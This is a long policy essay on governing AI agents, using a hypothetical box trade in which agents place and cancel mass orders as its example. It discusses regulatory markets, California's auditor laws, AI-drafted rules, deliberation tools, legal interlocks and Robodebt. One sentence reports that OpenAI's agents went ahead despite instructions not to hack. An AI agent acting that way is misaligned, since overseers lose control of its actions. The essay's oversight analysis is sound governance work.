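Hadfield and Clark propose that private regulators write the detailed requirements while governments keep control of the goals. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee. A government would first set the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Companies and nonprofits would apply for licences to regulate by showing that their methods achieve that outcome. The law would require every firm in the field to hire a licensed regulator, but firms could choose which one and switch later. The regulator could set rules, inspect the firm and fine it. The government would check the results and could suspend or revoke a regulator's licence if its clients did badly.

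In the box trade, a government might decide that cancelled agent orders should cost suppliers no more than 1 per cent of their sales. One private regulator could cap simultaneous orders, another could charge for each cancellation, and a third could build software that lets agents compare firm delivery dates without ordering. If the cancellation fee proved too low, the regulator could raise it within days.

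The scheme could therefore save a great deal of time in finding and revising methods, but it doesn't speed up the choice of outcome. Someone in government still has to choose the 1 per cent figure, and private regulators have no target until then. If suppliers and retailers disagree about the figure, that part of the novelty gap could last as long as it would under ordinary regulation.

A bigger difficulty is that firms will look for a lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark answer that regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency, because every licence holder would have to meet the same standard of results. Evidence from other fields suggests such a standard is hard to enforce. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where private garages do the testing and drivers choose the garage.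 Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Drivers whose cars failed were less likely to come back, so a strict garage lost business.

An experiment in India suggests a remedy. Polluting factories in Gujarat had to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

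This is strong evidence because the researchers chose the factories at random, but the package had several parts and the results don't show which mattered most. Rechecking readings is compatible with a regulatory market, but assigning the auditor isn't, because regulators compete when firms are free to choose between them. A government could keep the competition by letting firms choose while paying every regulator from a common levy, though a regulator would still want to attract clients.

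Rechecking also requires something to measure. A government can count car accidents, so a lenient regulator of self-driving cars would soon have a bad record. Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example is the risk that people might use AI to make biological weapons. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator, a company that tries to make their models help with such weapons, and a group of government-appointed experts would judge whether its tests warranted "high confidence" that the models were safe. Suppose a strict regulator's clients would cause one disaster every 100 years on average and a lenient regulator's clients would cause two. After ten years the strict regulator has about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record and the lenient one 82 per cent, so the government can't tell them apart by results, and the experts would have to judge their methods directly.

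Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can hire enough engineers or invent the technology that AI regulation needs, but their scheme requires officials who can tell a good private regulator from one that only seems good. Judging a regulator is easier than inventing the technology, so the scheme may still need less public expertise than direct regulation. But if officials rely on the private regulators to explain the subject to them, the industry will capture the government, which will then serve the firms it is supposed to control.

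The proposal includes safeguards against this. Governments could limit each regulator's market share. If one company regulated 80 per cent of AI developers, officials could hardly revoke its licence, because most developers would then have no regulator. Firms also need to be able to switch regulators easily, and each country could decide which regulators to license. In one illustration, a company selling facial recognition chooses a regulator that checks its training data and gains access to Canada and Japan, but the United Arab Emirates doesn't license that regulator because it has no confidence in the method. Governments with little money could rely on richer governments' checks, which would save effort but also spread any mistakes in those checks.

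### California's two laws

California has enacted part of this idea. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, 81 months after Clark and Hadfield first posted their proposal online. That is about a year less than OSHA takes to issue a standard.

SB 813 deals with "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply for this status, what they must prove, and how the state can revoke the status. An organisation may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. Each organisation must also send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any changes to its funding.

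AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors and is stricter about registration. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before selling or carrying out an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't examine their own work. An auditing firm can't assign someone to a company if that person had a major role there in the matter under audit during the previous 12 months. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove auditors from the register after giving them a chance to respond.

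| | Hadfield and Clark's proposal | California's laws |
|---|---|---|
| Public goal | Government sets outcomes for each field | No outcomes, only criteria for the organisations that assess AI |
| Duty to hire a private regulator or auditor | Yes | None |
| Power over AI developers | Private regulators can set requirements and collect fines | Auditors can only report and recommend |
| Payment | Firms pay the regulator they choose | Firms may pay, but not according to the result |
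| Penalty for a bad regulator or auditor | Loss of licence | Loss of status or removal from the register |
| Limit on market share | Possible | None |

The largest difference is that SB 813 is voluntary for AI developers. The statute expressly doesn't require them to hire an auditor, and those that do gain little legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit but doesn't have to treat it as decisive.

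Earlier drafts offered developers more legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that when the bill first proposed having private bodies certify AI systems, a certificate would have given the developer a defence against claims for injury or damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the final law has neither. Dropping them was wise, because either protection would have encouraged developers to seek out the most lenient certifier.

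Other changes weakened public control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the July version of the bill, in which a commission would set minimum and advanced safety standards and review them at least once a year. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, and that it was unclear whether their standards would need public comment. Both objections had merit. Legislators responded by removing the commission and its standards, and the final law requires the agency only to review its own criteria "regularly", without setting a date.

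The final AB 1405 also has looser limits on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. An earlier version, also on CalMatters, would have barred an auditor from accepting a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The signed law bars an individual auditor from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so the auditor can start work there the week after it ends.

Funding independent audits will also be difficult. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author. The new law doesn't mention such gifts, so the agency will have to decide whether they compromise an auditor's independence. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange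 a common fund, which would be closer to the method that worked in Gujarat.

The state agency estimated that running the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), which considered an earlier version of the bill. Registration fees may cover these costs. If 50 auditors split them equally, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which could keep out the small nonprofits that have done much of this work so far.

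The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney calls SB 813 the first AI safety law of its kind in the United States. Supporters can fairly argue that a state needs competent auditors before it can require audits, and business groups had opposed compulsory audits partly because no such profession existed. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step and more rules were likely to follow. Illinois legislators have already passed a bill requiring yearly audits of the largest AI developers. A draft bill in the US Congress would go further towards a regulatory market by having licensed organisations check those developers twice a year.

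### Guidance and promises about agents

Governments have issued guidance on AI agents much faster than they have passed laws. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access before they deploy it, make specific people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and teach users about its limits. The authority invited comments after publication and plans to keep revising the framework, so the framework resembles an interim rule without legal force. A retailer that followed the advice would probably require a person to approve unusual orders, but someone would still have to recognise that 400 orders for boxes were unusual.

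In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, a month after one of its centres asked the public how to make agents secure. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on identifying agents and controlling what they can do. The standards will be voluntary unless a later law or contract makes them compulsory. The research on identity may be the most useful part, because websites have had trouble recognising crawlers.

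Scientists and companies have tried to agree on good practice as well. After a conference in Singapore in May, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They published them in July as part of the Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs. Others are that people should be able to trace agents and interrupt them. The contributors consider some of these practices well established, but think those for groups of interacting agents still need research. Mass ordering is a problem of interacting agents, since each retailer's agent may be harmless by itself.

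Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which came 78 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

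| Measure | First public step | Publication | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Publication itself | January 2026 | None |
| US agent standards initiative | Request for comments, January 2026 | Launched February 2026, with standards to follow | None |
| Principles in the Singapore Consensus | Conference, May 2026 | July 2026 | None |
| White House accord | Signing itself | September 2026 | None |
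| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills in 2025 | September 2026 | Bind the state agency and auditors, but don't make developers seek an audit |

Guidance can still influence courts and companies. A judge deciding whether a retailer had been careless with its purchasing agent could ask whether the retailer had followed Singapore's guidance or something similar, and an insurer could require the retailer to follow it before providing cover. Over time, a voluntary standard might become the ordinary measure of reasonable care, even though the people who wrote it had no authority to bind anyone.

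Companies can also face legal trouble over a voluntary promise. If a company signed the accord and advertised an outside auditor but never hired one, a state could sue it over misleading statements, as California has sued OpenAI. A broken promise of "robust internal controls" would be much harder to prove, because each signatory can decide what that means.

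## Prototypes and pilots: AI that drafts rules and software that applies them

Guidance and voluntary promises can appear quickly because they leave most of the interpreting to someone else. Governments and researchers are now testing whether software can do some of that work. Drafting a rule, gathering public views, interpreting the rule and applying it to an act are separate tasks. In the box trade, one program might draft a cap of twenty simultaneous orders and another might collect the views of retailers and suppliers. A third might judge whether an order that the buyer expects to cancel breaches good faith, and a fourth might block the twenty-first order. None of these programs would decide how much loss suppliers should have to accept.

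### Drafting

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office within its cabinet. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, an AI system will link federal and local laws to court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and regularly suggest changes. Officials would still have to adopt any changes. The government expected the system to speed up law-making by up to 70 per cent, but the announcement gave no figure for how long law-making took before, so it can't be used to check that forecast.

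The US Department of Transportation has made bolder claims. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. At a demonstration a month earlier, a presenter had told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, points out that legal and policy experts usually do this work.

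None of these figures is a measurement. During the demonstration, Gemini quickly produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would become law. The department had also used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. To measure the saving, the department would have to compare similar rules written with and without AI, and count the time staff spent on corrections.

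OSHA took an average of 93 months to issue a standard, and 54 of those months came before the proposal. If drafting software had cut the 54 months to one, a standard would still have taken about 40 months. The real saving would be smaller, because a language model can't visit worksites or survey an industry.

At the Department of Transportation, people would still choose the subject, correct the draft and approve the rule. Public comments and court review would normally still follow. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (SEJ, 2026) reports warnings from former federal officials that courts may overturn rules made with AI. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a related concern that agencies will find it harder to explain and defend their decisions. A model can write a plausible justification for a speed limit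 on freight trains even if nobody at the agency has examined the evidence for that limit.

Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it made sense for agencies to try these tools, but with a lot of scepticism. Careful staff could save time by using a model to find related regulations or check a draft for contradictions. But the department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people are left to catch mistakes. Zerzan's standard was also low. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. If the department published ten times as many proposals, the unions, companies and safety groups that comment on them would still have the same amount of time to read them.

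### Gathering public views

For a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults which principles an AI system should follow. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement accepted by 90 per cent of each group scores 0.81, while one accepted by 95 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other scores 0.19. The researchers turned high-scoring statements into principles and trained a language model on them. They compared this model with one trained on principles that Anthropic had written itself.

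The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. Both models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. But the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

But this way of scoring removes contested questions. If 95 per cent of suppliers and 20 per cent of retailers wanted a cap on mass ordering, the cap would score 0.19 and be dropped. The surviving principles would mostly be ones both sides already accepted, such as honesty about delivery dates. The researchers also influenced the result by recruiting the participants, removing unsuitable or duplicate statements, and rewording the rest for training.

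Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the "Habermas Machine" to draft group statements for people who disagree. The software, described in *Science* in 2024, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought legitimate decisions should come from free and reasoned discussion. The experiments involved more than 5,700 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. Each participant wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted several group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. Participants ranked the most promising drafts and criticised the winner, and the software wrote a revised version.

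Participants preferred the software's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points during the process. The software also gave critics in the minority somewhat more influence on the revised statement than their numbers alone would have given them. A trial with 200 people, selected to resemble the British population, produced similar results.

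The 56 per cent is a narrow win, and the mediators were other participants, not professional facilitators. Participants never spoke to one another, and the statement they chose had no practical consequences. Retailers who profit from mass ordering might be less willing to change their minds.

The political scientist James Fishkin has described how hard it is to achieve mass participation, careful discussion and political equality together. In a 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues asked whether AI mediation could help. Others have worked on a larger scale. In an exercise lasting about a month in early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted on thousands of ideas for its future, and Google's software summarised the results. Later that year OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries, compared their views with its rules for its models, and adopted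 some of the suggested changes.

These methods can cut months from a consultation. With them, an agency could learn within weeks what suppliers and retailers think, and find compromises neither side had proposed. But an official or a company still has to decide what to do with the answers, and OpenAI, for example, could decline a change that the public wanted.

### From general goals to single commands

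The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett proposed in 2017 that software could combine the certainty of Kaplow's rules with the flexibility of his standards. They expected legislators to state only a goal, such as safe roads without unnecessary delays. Software would then predict which behaviour would best serve that goal in each situation and send the person a specific command, or "microdirective". A driver might see a speed limit calculated for the road and weather at that moment.

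In the box trade, the goal might be to let buyers compare delivery dates without costing suppliers more than 1 per cent of their sales. The software could allow an agent 12 simultaneous orders on a quiet night and three on a busy afternoon. The agent could always check its current limit, and nobody would have to write a separate rule for every market condition.

A microdirective would work very well against a novelty gap if software could predict the effects of new conduct. Software can learn safe speeds from millions of past journeys, but on the first night of mass ordering it would have no record of what cancelled orders cost suppliers. Casey and Niblett also left people to choose the goal, so that step would be no faster than in a regulatory market.

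### Asking an institution before acting

Hadfield and her co-authors propose Model Specification Institutions, each of which would convene citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries to write and maintain a public document about acceptable conduct. Each institution would publish examples of acts that comply with its document, and developers could use these examples in training. An agent with a difficult question could also query the institution while working. A jury of people might answer, or software might predict the jury's answer.

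A democratic procedure would determine how to choose the panels' members, as law does for judges and juries, whereas developers chose the participants in Collective Constitutional AI. A trade association could set up such an institution for its members to join voluntarily, or a state could run one and require agents to respect its answers on matters of law.

The box trade shows why membership matters. If the retailers' association set up an institution alone, suppliers would have no vote on mass ordering, and the institution's verdict would be little more than a buyers' policy. A joint institution would be fairer but would take longer to set up, because the two sides would have to agree on how to divide the seats.

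Human juries also limit how many new questions the institution can answer. Suppose agents send 10,000 queries a day and 1 per cent are too uncertain for the software. With 12 people on each jury, those 100 queries would need 1,200 jurors a day. If 90 of the queries repeated questions juries had already answered, 120 jurors would be enough. So the scheme depends on recognising when two purchases raise the same question, which is part of how judges decide whether to follow a precedent.

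### Checking each act against registered rules

Predicting a verdict doesn't stop an agent from ignoring it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a design meant to stop such an agent, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. A company would register each agent, link it to a legally responsible person or firm, and attach contracts and policies written in ordinary language and partly in code. Software next to the agent, called a legal interlock, would check each covered act against these documents before the agent could carry it out.

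The interlock can allow an act, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person, or forward it to a server with more information. If the agent delegates work to another agent, the second can't have more authority than the first. The interlock records its verdict and which version of the document it applied. This record remains after the company shuts an agent down, which should make it easier to find out who was responsible for a short-lived agent's purchases.

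Open-ended duties such as good faith are hard to write as code. Blycha and colleagues leave the duty in ordinary language and let the parties pair it with a narrower coded instruction. For example, a retailer and its suppliers might promise that their agents will act in good faith and add a coded limit of 20 simultaneous orders. An order within the limit could still be unfair, and the parties can name a human reviewer or an AI model to judge whether it is. In a later dispute, the ordinary language prevails over the code unless the contract says otherwise.

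The documents can also refer to statutes and court decisions, so an agent follows the current law without anyone rewriting its contracts. This depends on governments publishing law in a form software can use. Australia already lets software retrieve federal legislation as it stood on a given date, and the United States does the same for federal regulations. But most official registers don't send machine-readable notices when a law changes, and few governments publish rules as working code.

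Governments that have tried to turn rules into code have mostly chosen precise rules. An eligibility test for a benefit is much easier to code than a duty not to abuse a cancellation right. New South Wales translated a regulation on community gaming into code in 2020, and France's public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that most such projects are still pilots.

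Their own architecture is even less tested. They describe the best combination of controls for agents as an open empirical question, and offer further technical details only in confidential commercial discussions. They make a good case for keeping the rules outside the model, so that an agent can't change them and a company can replace the model without rewriting the rules. External rules would also have been useful in the 2026 incidents, in which OpenAI's agents went ahead despite instructions not to hack.

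### One purchase, from query to appeal

Suppose the box trade adopted both designs. At 2 a.m. on Monday, the retailer's agent plans to order from 400 suppliers and cancel all but one of the orders. It first describes the plan to the trade's Model Specification Institution. The published document says buyers must not abuse cancellation rights, but doesn't mention mass ordering. The software predicts that seven of 12 jurors would condemn the plan. Because the predicted vote is close, the institution refers the question to a human jury, which will meet on Wednesday.

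The retailer needs boxes sooner. Its contract has the coded limit of 20, so the legal interlock denies the plan. The agent tries again with 20 suppliers, which is within the limit. The AI model that the contract names as a reviewer flags this plan as possibly not in good faith, so the interlock escalates the decision to the purchasing manager, who approves it at nine o'clock. The agent places 20 orders, keeps one and cancels the rest.

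On Wednesday the jury decides that a buyer may place up to five orders at once for comparison. One of the 19 suppliers then claims compensation for its unsold stock, and the retailer points out that the interlock allowed the orders. The record shows the agent's plan, the version of the contract, the reviewer's doubt and the manager's approval, so nobody has to spend months working out who placed the orders.

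A court would still have to decide whether 20 orders breached good faith. It could consider the jury's answer, but would not have to follow it unless a law or contract required it to. If the case took as long as Moffatt's small claim against Air Canada, the first ruling would come 15 months later, and an appeal could add years. Meanwhile, other retailers could follow the jury's limit of five without being sure a court would accept it.

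Once the court had ruled, agents whose contracts referred to the relevant case law could apply the decision immediately. If a higher court later reversed it, the architecture would record the reversal and stop treating the decision as current law. Both updates could happen far faster than lawyers could rewrite thousands of contracts. But judges usually treat a ruling as an explanation of what the law already required, so the retailer could owe damages for orders the software had allowed before the ruling. The record might help the retailer argue that it had been careful, but it would not excuse the breach.

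*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes resolving disputes at machine speed in several tiers, drawing on an online arbitration service called Kleros. Kleros selects jurors at random from people who have deposited digital tokens, and pays those who vote with the majority. This encourages jurors to take the task seriously, but it also rewards them for guessing how the others will vote. When a breach is obvious, their shared guess will probably be right. In a less obvious case, such as mass ordering, jurors might settle on an answer only because they expect one another to choose it, as players do in the naming game.

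### Do models read a rule the same way?

Both designs can rely on an AI model to interpret a rule, so it matters whether different models reach the same answer. Luxi He and colleagues tested this in 2025 with principles like those developers write for chatbots. They asked a panel of models to apply the principles to 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real conversations. The models often disagreed about what a principle required. They became more consistent when the researchers rewrote ambiguous principles or gave the models guidance on interpretation, similar to the conventions courts use when reading statutes.

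In another study that year, Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave 12 leading models more than 300,000 scenarios in which two values conflicted. The models' behaviour differed substantially in over 70,000 of them. When three models judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's published rules, they agreed with one another only moderately. The models would disagree less often on ordinary requests, because the scenarios were deliberately difficult, but the cases that fall into a novelty gap are difficult too.

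Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues (2025) asked models whether ordinary words covered particular situations, as a judge might in an insurance dispute, and found that the same model could give a different answer when the form of the question changed. The answers also matched people's judgements only loosely. A retailer could exploit the sensitivity to wording by rephrasing its query about mass ordering until it received the answer it wanted. An institution could respond by requiring a standard form for queries and recording every attempt.

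Newer tests suggest that an outside layer of fixed rules can make models behave more alike. Blycha and colleagues report a June 2026 study in which Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues added such a layer, intended for government advice, to ten models. With the layer, the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates fell from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9, and every model became more accurate about when to refuse. A second study in August tested about 12,600 responses from four leading models and again found that each improved. Much of the benefit came from making the models use approved sources and cite them.

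These results are encouraging for routine questions with an official answer. But language models drafted and checked the questions in the June study, and some of the agreement came from giving the models the relevant policy text. The researchers recommend the August version only for advice given in a single exchange, and exclude highly autonomous agents. A purchasing agent deciding whether 20 orders are too many would have no approved source to consult.

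Blycha and colleagues propose naming in the contract the model that interprets each duty, and recording its version and inputs. This would prevent a retailer from switching to a more lenient model after a dispute has begun. But a retailer and a large supplier could still choose a lenient model at the start, when smaller suppliers who might be harmed aren't part of the negotiations.

### Robodebt

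Applying a rule consistently doesn't protect people if officials have automated the wrong rule. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, widely known as Robodebt, to claim money from people it said had been overpaid benefits. Software compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. Where the figures differed and a person didn't supply other evidence, the software divided the annual income evenly between the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

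Suppose a student earned 13,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. Averaging her earnings over the year would assign her $500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and the software would treat her as having hidden income in those 13.

The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so an average couldn't by itself prove a debt. Officers had previously investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for payslips. Under the new scheme, recipients had to find evidence themselves, sometimes from years earlier. The government went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week, and it unlawfully claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

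| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2014 | Government lawyers advise that the plan does not fit the law |
| July 2015 | A pilot begins |
| September 2016 | The government expands the automated version |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that averaging alone does not prove a debt |
| November 2019 | The government stops relying on averaging alone and concedes a test case in the Federal Court |
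| May 2020 | The government promises refunds |
| July 2023 | A royal commission publishes its report |
| September 2025 | The government agrees to pay a further $475 million in compensation |

The department used the unlawful method for 52 months from the start of the pilot, including 32 months after the tribunal's ruling. It didn't appeal. The ruling was a first-level decision that set no binding precedent, and the tribunal didn't publish it, so the department could go on averaging other people's incomes. In early 2019 a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department recalculated it as zero, which left her little to sue over. The department conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, in November.

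This was a speed gap because the law was clear enough for the government's own lawyers to warn of the problem, but the software repeated the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times before anyone with enough authority stopped it. Individual corrections did not help people who never complained. Many paid because they assumed an official letter must be right. Families told the royal commission that relatives had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

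Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt as an example of the harm automated decisions can do without adequate legal control. Some features of their design might have helped. If the department had published its averaging formula beside the section of the statute it was supposed to apply, outside lawyers could have seen the mismatch. A registry that recorded the 2017 ruling could have paused similar claims. But if the department had approved the formula, the interlock would have allowed and recorded every unlawful debt. An automated system also needs a rule that a successful appeal suspends all decisions based on the same reasoning, and someone outside the department to enforce it.

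### Old verdicts and changing rules

Software trained on past verdicts may keep applying them after people have changed their minds. If it predicts that a jury would condemn mass ordering, law-abiding agents will avoid the practice. Suppliers might later make mass ordering harmless, perhaps by charging a small reservation fee. But no new case would reach a jury, so the software would keep predicting verdicts based on what jurors thought before the fee existed.

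Hadfield and her co-authors would regularly check the predictions against real cases decided by juries, and the panels could revise their document at any time. This could work, provided the institution also checks high-confidence predictions. Suppose juries would now permit a fifth of the acts that the software predicts with high confidence they will condemn. A random check of 50 of these predictions a month should turn up about ten errors. Juries might never see these errors if they heard only cases with low-confidence predictions.

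The Autonomy Under Law Architecture handles learning more cautiously. A component that learns from past decisions may deny an act, escalate it or require further approval, but it can never turn a denial into permission. This prevents learning from gradually weakening a safeguard. It also means that mistaken restrictions accumulate, because only people can remove the restrictions that software adds. After a few years, an agent might need approval for dozens of harmless purchases because they resemble an earlier bad one.

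Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the way developers write down values is part of the problem. They say that when a principle is only a piece of text, people have to keep patching it as it fails in new situations. They would have AI systems also represent the reasons behind a value and its connections to other values, so the systems could apply it to cases nobody had considered. The reason for restricting mass ordering, for example, might be that suppliers shouldn't lose stock to buyers who don't want it. A system that represented this reason could permit the practice once suppliers charged for reservations. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Suppliers and retailers could also accept the same reason and still disagree about how much stock is too much to lose.

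Frequent updates would avoid frozen verdicts but make the rules less stable, and joining a costly boycott pays only if the rules last. The architecture partly addresses this by fixing the version of each contract that both parties' agents must use and recording every change, so two agents would not disagree merely because one had missed an update. But a supplier deciding whether to turn away a large customer needs confidence that the current version will remain in force, and knowing which version is current does not provide that.

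Microdirectives would be even harder for others to enforce. If each agent received its own limit, and the limit changed every hour, a supplier couldn't tell whether a retailer with 12 open orders had broken a rule. Casey and Niblett would answer that people need to know only the command addressed to them, and that the goal behind it stays the same. That is adequate when a central authority imposes the penalties, but not when a trade relies on its members to punish breaches, because they have to recognise when someone else has broken a rule.

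Hadfield and her co-authors reply that good legal institutions already combine change with stability, provided they follow known procedures and respect limits on their power. Some evidence comes from the Turkana, herders in Kenya who live largely without a central government. Mathew, Hadfield and colleagues found in 2025 that their elders could decide how to classify new situations but had little or no power to change long-standing norms. The comparison with software is distant, but it may be useful to separate decisions about new cases from changes to existing rules. A Model Specification Institution could answer a new question within days and then keep the answer for a year, unless it caused serious harm. Suppliers would know what to punish during that year, although some would have to live with a bad answer until it ended.

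## Legitimacy: arguments, surveys and experiments

A supplier who has to live with a bad rule for a year may reasonably ask who had the right to impose it. That question is harder to answer when rules are made quickly. An agency that caps mass ordering within a week has little time to hear from suppliers, and if software adjusts the cap every hour, nobody can comment on each change. The cap might still work well, so the dispute is over whether good results can make up for giving people less say.

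### Participation, procedure and results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation, mainly through elections and public debate, and output legitimacy comes from policies that solve their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how officials turn citizens' input into policy, and in particular on whether they work openly, consult people and answer for their decisions. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022), in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that government by algorithm challenges all three.

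In the box trade, a cap would gain input legitimacy if suppliers and retailers could influence it, and throughput legitimacy if the agency published its evidence and explained its choice. It would gain output legitimacy if suppliers lost less stock. On the day the cap takes effect, nobody knows whether it will work, yet people who want to skip the consultation usually appeal to results. Retailers and suppliers may also disagree about what counts as success.

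In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways, and drew a requirement from each failure. Rules must be general, public, clear, consistent with one another and reasonably stable. They must apply to future conduct and demand only what people can do, and officials must enforce them as written. Fuller thought a ruler who failed completely at any one of these had not made law at all, because people can't owe obedience to a rule they cannot know or follow.

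Hadfield and Weingast arrived at some of Fuller's requirements by working out when buyers would find a boycott worth joining. Fuller based his requirements on respect for people as responsible agents who can guide their own conduct, so they apply even if an agency does all the punishing. Robodebt, Australia's automated debt scheme, broke the last of these requirements because the department's formula did not match the statute.

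Stable limits matter less to an AI agent, which can check for changes every hour, than to a sales clerk who wants to know whether an order on the screen is allowed.

### Danaher's argument against opaque rule

In a 2016 article, the philosopher John Danaher argued that government by algorithm, which he called "algocracy", could be effective and still illegitimate. He started from the idea that people who must obey a decision should be able to take part in making it and understand the reasons for it. An opaque algorithm might choose better policies than any committee, but the better it performs, the harder it becomes for officials to justify overruling it, and people end up obeying decisions that nobody can explain to them. Danaher built on David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, that knowing the right answer does not give someone authority over people who can reasonably object. He doubted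 that human review would solve the problem, because reviewers who can't follow the system's reasoning may defer to it.

A rule can meet Fuller's requirements and still be open to Danaher's objection. Suppose an opaque model simulates the box trade and recommends a cap of 20 simultaneous orders. Everyone can read and follow that rule, but a supplier who thinks the cap should be 10 has no reasoning to dispute, because nobody knows why the model recommended 20.

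Human rule-makers can be opaque too. Legislators vote for reasons they don't admit, and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors have argued that people can inspect what goes into an algorithm's decisions far more thoroughly than they can inspect a person's motives. Their argument is good when someone publishes the algorithm's data and goal, but owners of commercial systems often keep both secret. A legislator who gives a poor reason for a cap can also lose the argument in public, and perhaps the next election.

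### Delay has victims too

People harmed while a question remains open have no say either. Until somebody rules on mass ordering, suppliers bear losses they never agreed to, from a practice no legislature has considered. Edelman and colleagues list slow renegotiation among the main reasons technology and institutions fail to match what people value, since democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades.

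If 200 retailers each use the trick 50 times a day, suppliers will face 7.3 million instances while they wait two years for a court ruling, but only 350,000 if an agency issues a temporary cap after 35 days.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) defines power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. By that definition, a retailer whose agent can tie up stock at 400 suppliers has gained power over them without anyone's permission. The retailer could answer that people may do whatever the law does not forbid, and that this freedom itself has democratic backing. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that powers already granted by law need no new approval. But they think approval is necessary when automation changes what a decision-maker can do to people, and placing 400 orders in a minute looks like such a change.

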